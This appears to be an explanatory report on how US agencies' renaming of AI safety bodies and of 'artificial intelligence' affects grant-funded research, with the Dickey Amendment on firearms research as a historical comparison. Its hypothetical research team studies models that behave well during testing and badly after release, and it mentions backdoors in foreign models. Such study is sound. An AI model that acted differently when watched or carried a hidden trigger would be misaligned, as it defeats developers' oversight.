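# How Changes in Government Funders' Vocabulary Affect AI Safety Research

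## How does a funding agency's wording reach a research project?

Government agencies that fund or take part in research have to describe what they want, and the terms they choose appear in calls for proposals, application forms, contracts and the names of institutions. In AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, those terms have changed quickly. Since 2025 the US executive branch has removed "safety" from the names of two of its bodies, and since September 2026 its official replacement for "artificial intelligence" has been "Super Intelligence" (SI). Researchers who depend on such agencies may change the questions they study or only the words they use to describe them, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

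### The funders and the field

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research across most of science and engineering. It runs no laboratories of its own, according to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide*, so it shapes science mainly by choosing which outside proposals to fund. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund research in medicine and public health and also run their own laboratories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, works on measurement and technical standards, often jointly with companies and universities.

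The US institute is part of NIST and opened as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It tests commercial AI systems, chiefly for national security risks. NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, which was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026 and is now the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The UK institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds outside researchers, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

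"AI safety" in the narrow sense covers harm that nobody intended, such as when a system resists correction or pursues a goal its developers did not mean to give it. The wide sense also includes deliberate misuse, such as using a chatbot to help make a pathogen. "AI security" concerns adversaries who attack AI systems, for instance by stealing a model, or who use AI to carry out attacks. "AI fairness" concerns whether a system treats groups of people differently without good reason, as when a hiring program turns down more women than equally qualified men.

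These fields overlap a good deal. Work on AI and biological weapons counts as security research and, in the broad sense, as safety research. One group in the NIST consortium has "Bias Effects" in its name, but NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists its subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack, all with intelligence analysts in mind. A scientist whose work falls in the overlap can honestly describe it with any of several labels. Scientists who study whether a future system might escape human control, or who measure racial gaps in error rates, have fewer labels to choose from.

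### From the call to the renewal

A hypothetical university team wants to know whether a language model, a system trained to produce text, can behave well while its developers test it and badly after release. The team plans to train small models to behave this way and see which tests detect it. The project's working title is "AI Safety Tests That Models Cannot Game", and the team hopes for an NSF grant.

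A funding agency's wording first reaches a research project through the call for proposals, before researchers start writing. NSF gives applicants at least 90 days to respond to a call, which may add its own review criteria to the two that apply to all NSF proposals. Since August 2025, Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, has required senior political appointees or their designees to approve each call. If a call contains "secure SI" but not "safety", a safety research team has to guess whether it is welcome. Teams that guess "no" and never apply don't appear in NSF's records, which makes the effect of the wording harder to measure.

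Applicants can ask a programme officer, the NSF scientist in charge of a funding area, whether an idea fits. NSF's *Merit Review Process*, a set of slides by NSF staff, carries the motto "Ask Early, Ask Often!" The officer's advice doesn't bind NSF, but the same officer will later recommend for or against the proposal, so a remark that "robustness" might be received better than "safety" is hard to ignore. The officer may also make that remark by phone, in which case researchers who study grant language won't find it.

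The team then writes the application, and the form may supply the vocabulary. For example, on the current form for joining its consortium, NIST asks organisations for expertise in areas including "Super Intelligence Metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement) and "Super Intelligence Explainability and Interpretability". Further down the form, NIST still asks what "AI expertise" the applicant will bring.

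At NSF, staff first check that the proposal follows the rules and may return it without review if it does not. In most cases, at least three outside experts then judge it on intellectual merit, which is the quality of the research, and broader impacts, which are its possible effects on society. The invented team would probably argue under broader impacts that its tests make AI safer, so a change in what the government counts as a benefit would affect its proposal there. Most reviewers are academics, who have no duty to adopt the government's vocabulary. Their reviews do not settle the decision, because the programme officer also considers the balance of the whole portfolio before making a recommendation. The division director normally gives final approval on the scientific side.

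Under Executive Order 14332, a review panel or programme office must discuss an application with a senior appointee, or that person's designee, before the agency issues an award. Peer review may continue, but only as advice, and appointees may not "routinely defer" to it. Awards must also, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". An applicant who used to write for three specialists now also has to write for a reader who may know those priorities well but have little knowledge of language models.

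If the team wins the grant, NSF publishes an award abstract, a public summary of the project that anyone can search by keyword. Most studies of grant language count words in these abstracts. The abstracts are imperfect evidence of what scientists think, because NSF staff may edit a title or abstract before publication. If an abstract doesn't mention "safety", the team may have left the word out or NSF staff may have removed it.

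The team files progress reports throughout the project, and the reporting system can change during that time. UCSF's *NSF Policy Supplement*, a notice from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that NSF is adapting its system to "Gold Standard Science", the Trump administration's label for its rules on research quality. Appointees must also review awards every year for consistency with agency priorities, and the order directs agencies to write terms into grants that allow immediate termination "for convenience". A project that fit the agency's priorities at the start may therefore no longer fit them in its third year, even if the research has not changed. To renew its funding, the team must compete again under the call in effect at that time.

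Most applicants repeat part of this process. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals to NSF for every award they receive, and they must substantially revise a declined proposal before resubmitting it. Each round gives them another chance to change their wording, and some probably do.

A new phrase from the White House does not immediately bind grant-holders. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) puts Acts of Congress first among the rules that govern a federal grant, followed by regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the individual award. Executive Order 14332 told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to revise the government-wide grant rules, and NSF delayed its new grant guide to wait for the result. OMB's May 2026 proposal would require the goals of every grant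 programme to be "aligned with administration policies and priorities".

NSF then proposed a draft guide that matched many of OMB's changes before OMB had made them final (Cobb 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). In November, Van Deelen (2026) reported in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had backed away from the plan. Congress has blocked the OMB rule until 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences. An agency can evidently start to adopt official language before it has to, and applicants who watch the agency may start even earlier.

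### Grants, cooperative agreements and CRADAs

The force of an agency's wording depends on its legal relationship with the researchers. A grant funds work that the researchers direct, while a cooperative agreement funds work in which agency staff are substantially involved. Grants are the usual form at NSF, which expected about 10,800 of its roughly 12,900 awards in fiscal year 2024 to be new research grants. Executive Order 14332 covers both grants and cooperative agreements.

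A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) states that the agency may contribute staff, facilities and equipment but cannot give its partner funds, though the partner can give funds to NIST. A sample contract for a group unrelated to AI, NIST's *Food Nutrition and Safety (FNS) Measurements and Methods Consortium*, has the same clause.

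| | Grant | Cooperative agreement | CRADA with NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money for the partner | Yes | Yes | None |
| Control of the work | Researchers, who report to the agency | Researchers, with substantial agency involvement | Both sides, under an agreed research plan |
| Publication | Normally the researchers' decision | Depends on the terms of the agreement | Some information can stay confidential for up to five years |
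| What the agency can withdraw | Funds | Funds and collaboration | Access and standing |

Publication rights under cooperative agreements vary. NIST's *General Terms and Conditions* (2004), written for a programme that supported industrial technology at the time, had separate clauses on substantial involvement, publication and the use of NIST's name. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), NIST may protect results for up to a year if its lead scientist considers it appropriate. In extraordinary cases, and with the laboratory director's approval, it may withhold publication of its own CRADA research for up to five years.

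The NIST consortium suggests that a CRADA can give the government influence over a partner's language even though the partner gets no federal money. Members work with NIST staff and one another, help draft documents that may become industry standards, and can name themselves as NIST's collaborators. A company that sells AI systems may value these benefits more than a modest grant. When NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026, existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

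The amendment also requires members to use a set paragraph when they describe the consortium in public. The paragraph gives the consortium's purpose as "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Members may repost official announcements if NIST is the original source, and NIST asks them to submit drafts of outside articles, such as op-eds, for clearance. These rules cover what members tell the public about the consortium, not their own research papers. An ordinary NSF grant has no equivalent rules, even though it provides funding and the consortium does not.

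### Four kinds of change

The mildest change is to replace one term with another for the same thing. For example, NASA's explainer now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) was published more than two years before that term came into official use. NSF's web page for this area of research is now titled *Super Intelligence*. A replaced term can still mislead, since researchers had long used "superintelligence", one word, for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, while a grant for "Super Intelligence" may concern software that sorts satellite images.

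Officials give a proposal or grant extra review if it contains a flagged word, and a forbidden word disqualifies it. Using either kind of word is therefore risky, even when the research is eligible. Applicants often do not know exactly which words count, so some avoid more words than they need to. This is self-censorship, because they act out of fear of consequences and not on orders.

A rewritten list of priorities changes which research the agency wants to fund. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute commits to concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers does not fit that description, and rewording the proposal would not make it fit. Rewritten priorities therefore probably change research more than replaced terms do.

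An institution's new name is weak evidence that its work has changed. The US institute has been renamed twice. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems", and the description of CAISSI repeats that sentence almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The consortium's renaming came with a larger change in its stated scope. In 2023 NIST invited organisations "interested in AI safety". In 2026 it announced a wider scope that includes promoting American technology, though it also said that much of the earlier work would continue.

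Governments tend to introduce a new name together with new priorities, and often with a new budget. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which change influenced researchers.

### Four responses

Return to the invented team, and suppose that "AI safety" has become an unwelcome phrase just as its grant comes up for renewal.

The team might *relabel* its project, which means describing the same research in different words. It could change the title to "Reliable Measurement of SI Systems" and mention national competitiveness in the summary, then run the experiments it had already planned. Relabelling takes an afternoon, though the team may lose some readers who search for the old term.

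Alternatively, the team makes a *topic shift*, which means it changes the question it studies. It now asks whether foreign models contain backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has planted to make a model misbehave. The team can reuse much of its equipment and some of its code, but it now studies sabotage instead of bad behaviour that might arise unintentionally in training.

*Abandonment* means dropping the line of research or leaving the field. For example, the professor might turn to chip design, and the doctoral student might take a job at a software company. *Defiance*, the remaining option, means keeping the proposal's title and question unchanged and either submitting it anyway, accepting the risk, or taking it to a private foundation.

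A fall in the number of NSF award abstracts containing "AI safety" could result from any of the four responses, including relabeling, which leaves the science unchanged. The phrase disappears if the team relabels or abandons its work, and most likely if it shifts topic. It also disappears if the team defies the agency and NSF declines the proposal, because a declined proposal has no award abstract.

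To tell them apart, someone has to read the team's methods, data and later papers. Relabelling and topic shift are the hardest pair to separate, since a team may keep its old experiments and add one on backdoors to please the funder. A workable test for relabelling is whether the same result would answer the questions in both the old proposal and the new one. For example, a finding that the team's models pass every test and then misbehave after release, with no saboteur involved, would answer the question in "Reliable Measurement of SI Systems" but not the one in the project on foreign backdoors.

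## Which words has the US government changed in its AI research since 2025?

Since March 2025, US officials have rewritten one research agreement twice, renamed the US institute twice and the NIST consortium once, and replaced the official name for AI. The table gives the old and new wording for each change and who has to follow it.

| When | Text | Before | After | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
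| March 2025 | CRADA for the NIST consortium | Asks for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" | Omits all three and adds "reducing ideological bias" | Organisations that sign |
| June 2025 | Name of the US institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nobody outside government |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, on NIST's risk framework | References to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change | Instruction to remove them | NIST |
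| May 2026 | Name and amended CRADA of the consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | Organisations that sign |
| September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | "Artificial Intelligence", "AI" | "Super Intelligence", "SI" | Executive departments and agencies |
| Autumn 2026 | Name of the US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Nobody outside government |
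| Autumn 2026 | NSF focus area | Artificial Intelligence | Super Intelligence | NSF |
| October 2026 | NIH notice NOT-OD-27-011 | "Artificial intelligence systems" | "[Super] intelligence systems" | NIH |

### The 2025 research agreement

In March 2025, NIST issued a new cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to the members of its consortium. Wired first reported the changes, in a story that also ran in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. According to Wired, NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic (machine-made) content and on tools "for authenticating content and tracking its provenance". NIST now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and asked one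 working group for testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

The new phrases closely match an executive order that President Trump had signed that January. The order's stated purpose is American dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", and in it Trump also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked with the institute, told Wired that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". Wired could not establish whether anyone there had helped draft them. NIST staff may have copied the phrases on their own initiative, since Trump had just revoked the order that created the institute. Biderman was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to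 exist".

"Ideological bias" and "AI fairness" both concern bias, but they call for different experiments. A fairness team might check whether a loan program makes more mistakes about poor applicants than rich ones. A team that studies ideological bias might ask a chatbot the same policy question in left-wing and right-wing phrasing and compare the answers. Results from the loan experiment would not answer the question about the chatbot, so a fairness team that followed NIST's new priority would be making a topic shift. The new topic is legitimate, and people on both sides of politics have reason to care about it. Wired pointed to a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views.

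The removal of "AI safety" from the list of desired skills is harder to interpret. Nothing that Wired quoted forbade members to study safety, and Wired was uncertain whether the new wording would have much effect on most researchers' work. Still, an organisation whose main expertise was in AI safety could no longer point to a line in the agreement that asked for it. For about three months, the AI Safety Institute worked with partners under an agreement that no longer listed AI safety among the skills they should have. One researcher at a partner organisation, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal, told Wired that the deletions spoke for themselves.

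### The institute's new mission and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

The institute's stated mission changed along with its name. In its 2024 strategy, the institute said that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and it aimed to advance the science of AI safety. Under the 2025 mission, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests systems for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and looks for backdoors in foreign models. It also represents the United States against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Nearly all the dangers in the mission involve an adversary,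 such as a hacker, a terrorist or a foreign state. The mission does not explicitly mention systems that resist correction when no adversary is involved, which is the central worry of AI safety in the narrow sense. The institute can still test for risks that its mission statement omits.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance for organisations on identifying and managing the risks of their AI systems. Some of these references are part of its advice. For example, it recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, so NIST could not remove those words without also withdrawing the recommendation.

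The framework and some of its older vocabulary have remained in use since the Action Plan's instruction to NIST. When NIST retitled its AI topic page "Super intelligence" in September 2026, the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" and, beneath it, a concept note for a companion guide on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". "Trustworthy AI" was a popular phrase in the Biden years, and the Action Plan had not asked NIST to remove it.

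The same plan recommended a research programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with the US institute and NSF as partners. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, and control is the study of how to prevent a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Many researchers would consider both part of AI safety. A team working on tests that models cannot game could still find its subject in official policy in July 2025, a month after "safety" was removed from the institute's name, if it knew which other terms to look for.

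### The consortium's new name and old task groups

On 29 May 2026, NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name, almost a year after the word was dropped from the institute's name. NIST changed its description of the consortium's founding at the same time. Its original web page for the consortium described members' work on standards as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world". In the 2026 announcement, NIST describes the same founding, with the same figure of more than 280 organisations, as "laying a foundation for global AI metrology". The announcement includes the consortium's former name but does not mention that safety had been its purpose.

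NIST has been less consistent about how much of the work would change. It promised in the announcement that the consortium would continue "some of its previous work". Two months later, in answers to members' questions, it wrote that "much" of that work would continue.

The six task groups that NIST announced suggest that "much" may be nearer the truth:

- One group drafts early versions of standards for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements.
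- Another builds a tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in an existing NIST programme.
- A third looks for gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation.
- A fourth writes templates for documenting datasets, models and tests.
- The "Bias Effects" group works on the weaknesses of language models that matter to intelligence analysts.
- The group on chemical and biological security is one that NIST is restarting from the old consortium.

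"Risk", "validity", "bias" and "security" all remain in the names of these groups. Misinformation is still the first problem listed for the "Bias Effects" group, which NIST runs with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Ten months earlier, the Action Plan had directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from the risk framework. NIST may have considered the subject still acceptable in work for the intelligence services, or it may have read the instruction as applying only to the framework.

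The original consortium had a working group on synthetic content, but none of the six new groups has synthetic content or AI fairness as its stated subject. NIST cut both subjects from the agreement in March 2025, and that deletion seems to have lasted. But the hypothetical team from the previous section could join the third group and run the experiments it had already planned, because how to build tests that models cannot game is an open question in evaluation science.

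### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026; Federal Register document 2026-20321), which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had proposed the new term to the UN General Assembly a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on the social network Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of the more than 50,000 people who voted chose "super". According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation. The term "artificial intelligence" goes back to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a research workshop.

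The order covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents of the executive branch. Agencies must comply only "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and the order is not retroactive. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are unless a later act changes them. An NSF grant awarded for "artificial intelligence" in 2025 therefore still uses that term.

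The order defines Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That section covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Trump's January 2025 order used the same section to define "AI", so the two orders use different names for the same set of systems.

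The definition fits poorly with the reasons given for the new name. In the order, Trump justifies the name by the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models, which do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But the statute sets no minimum level of capability, so the official term "Super Intelligence" also covers spam filters, which make predictions and decisions for an objective that a human has set.

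This could change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, until 28 November 2026 (60 days) to propose a new legal definition for Congress to consider. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the proposal must also deal with existing references to AI in statutes and any further executive action needed. Wiley Rein lists laws that a new definition could affect, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the provisions authorising NIST's work on AI standards and AI research at NSF and the Energy Department. Eight days after the deadline, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the official one.

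The outcome of this task matters more to researchers than the change of term. As long as "Super Intelligence" means the same thing "AI" did, no project gains or loses eligibility. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, such as one limited to frontier systems, a programme authorised for Super Intelligence research might no longer cover work on simpler models. Much safety research uses small models because they are cheap to train and easy to inspect.

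### How the order reached the funders

NIST retitled its topic page by 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. NSF put a notice on its web page for the field, citing the order and saying it was "working to update its communications". NSF now writes that it "has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s", which is true only under the new definition. Its National AI Research Institutes keep their name, and a link on the page labelled "Find funding in SI" runs a search for "artificial intelligence", presumably because NSF's calls for proposals mostly still use that term.

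NIH changed its vocabulary more formally. On 23 October it issued notice NOT-OD-27-011, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), in the guide where it announces funding opportunities and changes to grant policy. The notice consists mainly of the statutory definition of AI, with "Super" in square brackets where Congress wrote "Artificial". It directs questions to NIH's "Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer". The notice does not tell applicants which term to use, so a medical researcher who wants to train software to read X-rays has to guess whether a proposal that calls it AI will look out of date or disobedient. On its grants website, NIH (2026) warns only that visitors "may see both terms" during the transition.

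Josh Dinner obtained internal NASA documents and recordings of meetings for Space.com. He reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026) that senior officials were pushing staff to speed up changes to the agency's communications and digital systems, which worried some employees. NASA retitled its explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* as part of the same effort. The changes don't concern what NASA's scientists study, though staff who rename databases and web pages have less time for other work.

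By early December most officials were complying, but Giella found several large departments using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". The State Department described Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their titles. The site menu on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the order still had an entry for "Lead the World in AI".

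The Energy Department's list is the most informative of these cases because it shows official and scientific language side by side. The department wrote the headline, and the research teams probably wrote the project titles, one of which is "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", or AXIS for short. Changing "AI" to "SI" would spoil the acronym AXIS, which may be reason enough to keep that title. The teams may also have chosen their titles before the order existed, so the list isn't evidence that they defied it. It does show that the department was willing to announce awards for "AI" projects about two months into the new policy, which should reassure applicants who wonder whether using "AI" will disqualify them.

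### "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence"

The new official term is almost identical to "superintelligence", the research term for AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the older term widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It usually refers to predicted future systems, and much AI safety research is about how people could keep control of one.

"Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same, and in print only a space and two capital letters separate them. Writers don't use either consistently. NSF and NIST often write "super intelligence" without the capitals, while Giella's headline about the order and the summary above Dickey's article both use "superintelligence" as one word. The abbreviation "SI" is also ambiguous at NIST, where it has long stood for the International System of Units, which includes the metre and the kilogram.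 NIST's consortium now seeks expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology", but "SI metrology" already refers to a different and much older part of the agency's work.

The confusion is worse in discussions of danger. In the week of Giella's article, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. Under the federal definition, that would outlaw everything the term covers, including spam filters. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had recently warned that people could hardly hope to control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. That warning makes little sense if the word covers software that agencies have used for decades. Trump seemed to switch between the two meanings in early December, when he praised the new term as more accurate, then said the technology "might be too super" at times and required some care.

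Safety researchers who study the control of superhuman systems used to be able to describe their subject with one word, "superintelligence". If they use it in a proposal now, a reviewer in their field will understand it, but a political appointee may think the proposal is about AI in general. They can avoid this by defining the term or writing "AI that exceeds human ability". Mechanically replacing "AI safety" with "Super Intelligence safety" can cause the opposite mistake, because the new phrase sounds like the study of superhuman systems even when the project is about errors in medical software.

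The collision will also distort later research on grant language. The number of award abstracts containing "super intelligence" will probably rise steeply from late 2026, and the number containing "artificial intelligence" may fall by a similar amount, even if no scientist changes topic. Counts of "superintelligence" could also rise if staff or applicants leave out the space.

### Who has to use the new words

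Executive Order 14434 binds executive departments and agencies, but not Congress, the courts, the states, companies or universities. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House from California, has promised that from 2027 Congress will reserve "SI" for models that reach or come close to superintelligence in the older sense. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The AI Action Plan's instruction about the risk framework was also addressed to a federal agency, NIST, and organisations outside government can ignore the framework because it is voluntary.

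Unlike the other documents, the two CRADAs are contracts that bind the organisations that sign them. The parts of the 2025 agreement that Wired quoted list the skills and priorities NIST wanted, which steer members' work without forbidding any research. The 2026 amendment directly restricts speech through a set paragraph about the consortium, and NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" if it learns that members have gone beyond that wording.

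That paragraph predates the order and uses the old terms "NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium" and "use of AI". Because the order does not change existing contracts, a member that signed the amendment in the summer of 2026 must still say "AI" when describing the consortium, even though NIST employees dealing with that member must say "SI". This would change only if NIST has amended the text again.

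Neither the order nor the NIH notice requires grant applicants to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" ("SI"). But Wiley Rein expects agencies to start using "SI" in their calls for proposals, and the 2025 order on grantmaking gives political appointees a say in which proposals win. Giella reports that Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". An applicant who knows this may well put "Super Intelligence" in the title to be safe and leave the rest of the proposal unchanged.

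## What did the Dickey Amendment do to firearms research?

The government changed its AI vocabulary too recently for the full effect to show in published research, because papers often appear years after the grants that paid for them. Firearms research provides an older example. In 1996 Congress added an ambiguous phrase about gun control to a public health agency's budget, and several teams have since counted the firearms research published before and after.

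### The 1996 rider

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began to treat gun violence as a health problem and fund studies of it. In the best known of these studies, published in 1993, the physician Arthur Kellermann and colleagues reported that having a gun in the home was associated with a higher risk of homicide there. The economist John Lott objects in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (2019) that people in danger are more likely to buy a gun, so the gun may not have caused the higher risk.

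The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights lobby, accused the CDC of bias and campaigned to close the centre that had funded such studies. An NRA lobbyist quoted by HuffPost later complained that researchers had presented gun ownership as "a disease that needed to be eradicated".

The centre survived, but Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a rider (an extra provision) to a spending bill. This rider, known as the Dickey Amendment, barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control".

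The rider did not mention research, so the CDC could still legally fund a study of whether guns in the home make suicide more likely, provided that nobody used the money to campaign for gun control. The rider also did not apply to the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the Justice Department, which went on funding gun studies. Congress did not extend similar wording to NIH until 2011.

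Congress also took away the CDC's money for firearms research. The agency had $2.6 million for this work in the year before the rider took effect, and the same amount then went to research on traumatic brain injury, according to Gurrey, McCauley and colleagues (2021) in *Firearm-related research articles in health sciences by funding status and type*. Because the amounts matched, CDC staff probably learned more about what Congress wanted from the budget change than from the rider's text.

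### Why the CDC avoided more than the rider forbade

Some uses of CDC money were plainly illegal after 1996, such as advertisements for a handgun ban, but research was harder to judge. If a CDC-funded study found more suicides in homes with guns, and campaigners cited it in support of a new law, a hostile member of Congress could say that the CDC had promoted gun control. The official who approved the grant could not have predicted this, because the risk depended on the study's result. That official had little to gain by approving the study and could endanger the whole centre's budget by doing so.

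Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues (2013) write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the amendment "created uncertainty among CDC officials and researchers about what could be studied". Mark Rosenberg, a former head of the CDC's injury centre, said that the loss of grants had "terrorized people". Gurrey and colleagues note that the CDC's spending on firearms research had fallen by 96% by 2012. Part of that fall was the lost $2.6 million. But the CDC could have moved some of its other funds to firearms research and mostly chose not to, which is self-censorship by a funder.

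The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, disputes this account. In a 2018 post quoted in TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence*, it argued that the CDC "was never barred from any such research". Its examples included CDC work on guns and suicide, on lead and noise at shooting ranges, and on gun violence in Wilmington, Delaware.

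The association is right about the law, and its list corrects the claim that all CDC work on guns stopped. But the list includes a study of lead at shooting ranges, which few people would see as gun-control advocacy, and the Wilmington study came out in 2015, after President Obama had told the CDC to resume research. The list is what one would expect from an agency that still studied guns but avoided the dispute over gun laws.

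Researchers outside government also adapted. Gurrey and colleagues found 221 articles from 2000 to 2019 that acknowledged a federal grant. NIH helped fund 127 of them and the CDC only 50. The NIH money came mostly from institutes for mental health, drug abuse, child health and alcohol. The team infers that researchers often got this money by linking guns to a better-funded problem.

Some of this was probably relabelling and some a change of topic. A team that wanted to study gun suicide could describe the same project as suicide prevention, or it could study how alcohol affects gun owners instead. Funding statements in published articles don't show which happened. Applicants had little official language to copy before 2013, when NIH first used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement, according to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, a history of the field.

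### A 64% fall and a 328.6% rise

Ladapo and colleagues compared publications on firearms and young people with publications on other leading causes of death, before and after the rider. They needed the comparison because the medical literature as a whole was growing fast. Their approach resembles difference-in-differences, which estimates an effect by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. If articles on other causes of death multiply and articles on guns do not, the cause is probably something specific to guns, though it could be either the wording or the lost funding.

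The most quoted figure comes from a letter in JAMA Internal Medicine by Ted Alcorn, who worked for the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety. Alcorn explained in the interview *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016) that the share of scientific research devoted to gun violence fell by 64% in the roughly fifteen years to 2012. The number of articles had stayed roughly level while the rest of science grew. Everytown, which had supported the study, wrongly described the result as a 64% fall in articles in its press release *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016). HuffPost first reported a 64% fall in spending, then corrected this to a 64% fall in publications, which was still wrong.

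*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020) also measured articles on American gun violence as a share of all articles, in this case in the clinical, life and social sciences. It used a statistical method to find the years in which the trend changed direction. The share rose by about 18% a year from 1984 to 1996 and had no clear trend from then until 2002. It fell by about 8% a year from 2002 to 2011, a total drop of more than half, and then rose by about 20% a year.

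The fall therefore began six years after the rider. Chien and colleagues suggest that the effect built up slowly because papers from old grants continue to appear after the money stops. They also found no statistically significant fall in clinical science, where NIH is a much larger funder than the CDC. The rider did not yet apply to NIH. Both points are consistent with the loss of CDC support having caused the fall. But six years is a long delay, and the steep drop in US gun homicide in the 1990s may have made the subject seem less urgent.

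Gurrey and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for original studies of firearm injury with at least one American author, and found 812 from 2000 to 2019. The annual number rose from 24 to 162, an increase of 575%. Their abstract gives the increase as 328.6%, but that figure is for only the articles with a declared funder, which rose from 21 to 90.

Funded articles more than quadrupled over the same period, but their share of all articles fell from 87.5% to 55.6% because articles without a declared funder rose even faster, from 3 to 72. The team points out that the starting share may also have been unusually high, because some articles published in 2000 probably came from CDC grants awarded before the rider.

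| Source | Years | What the author or authors counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcorn | 1998–2012 | Articles on gun violence | All scientific articles | Fell 64% |
| Chien and colleagues | 2002–2011 | Articles on US gun violence in three fields | All articles in those fields | Fell about 8% a year |
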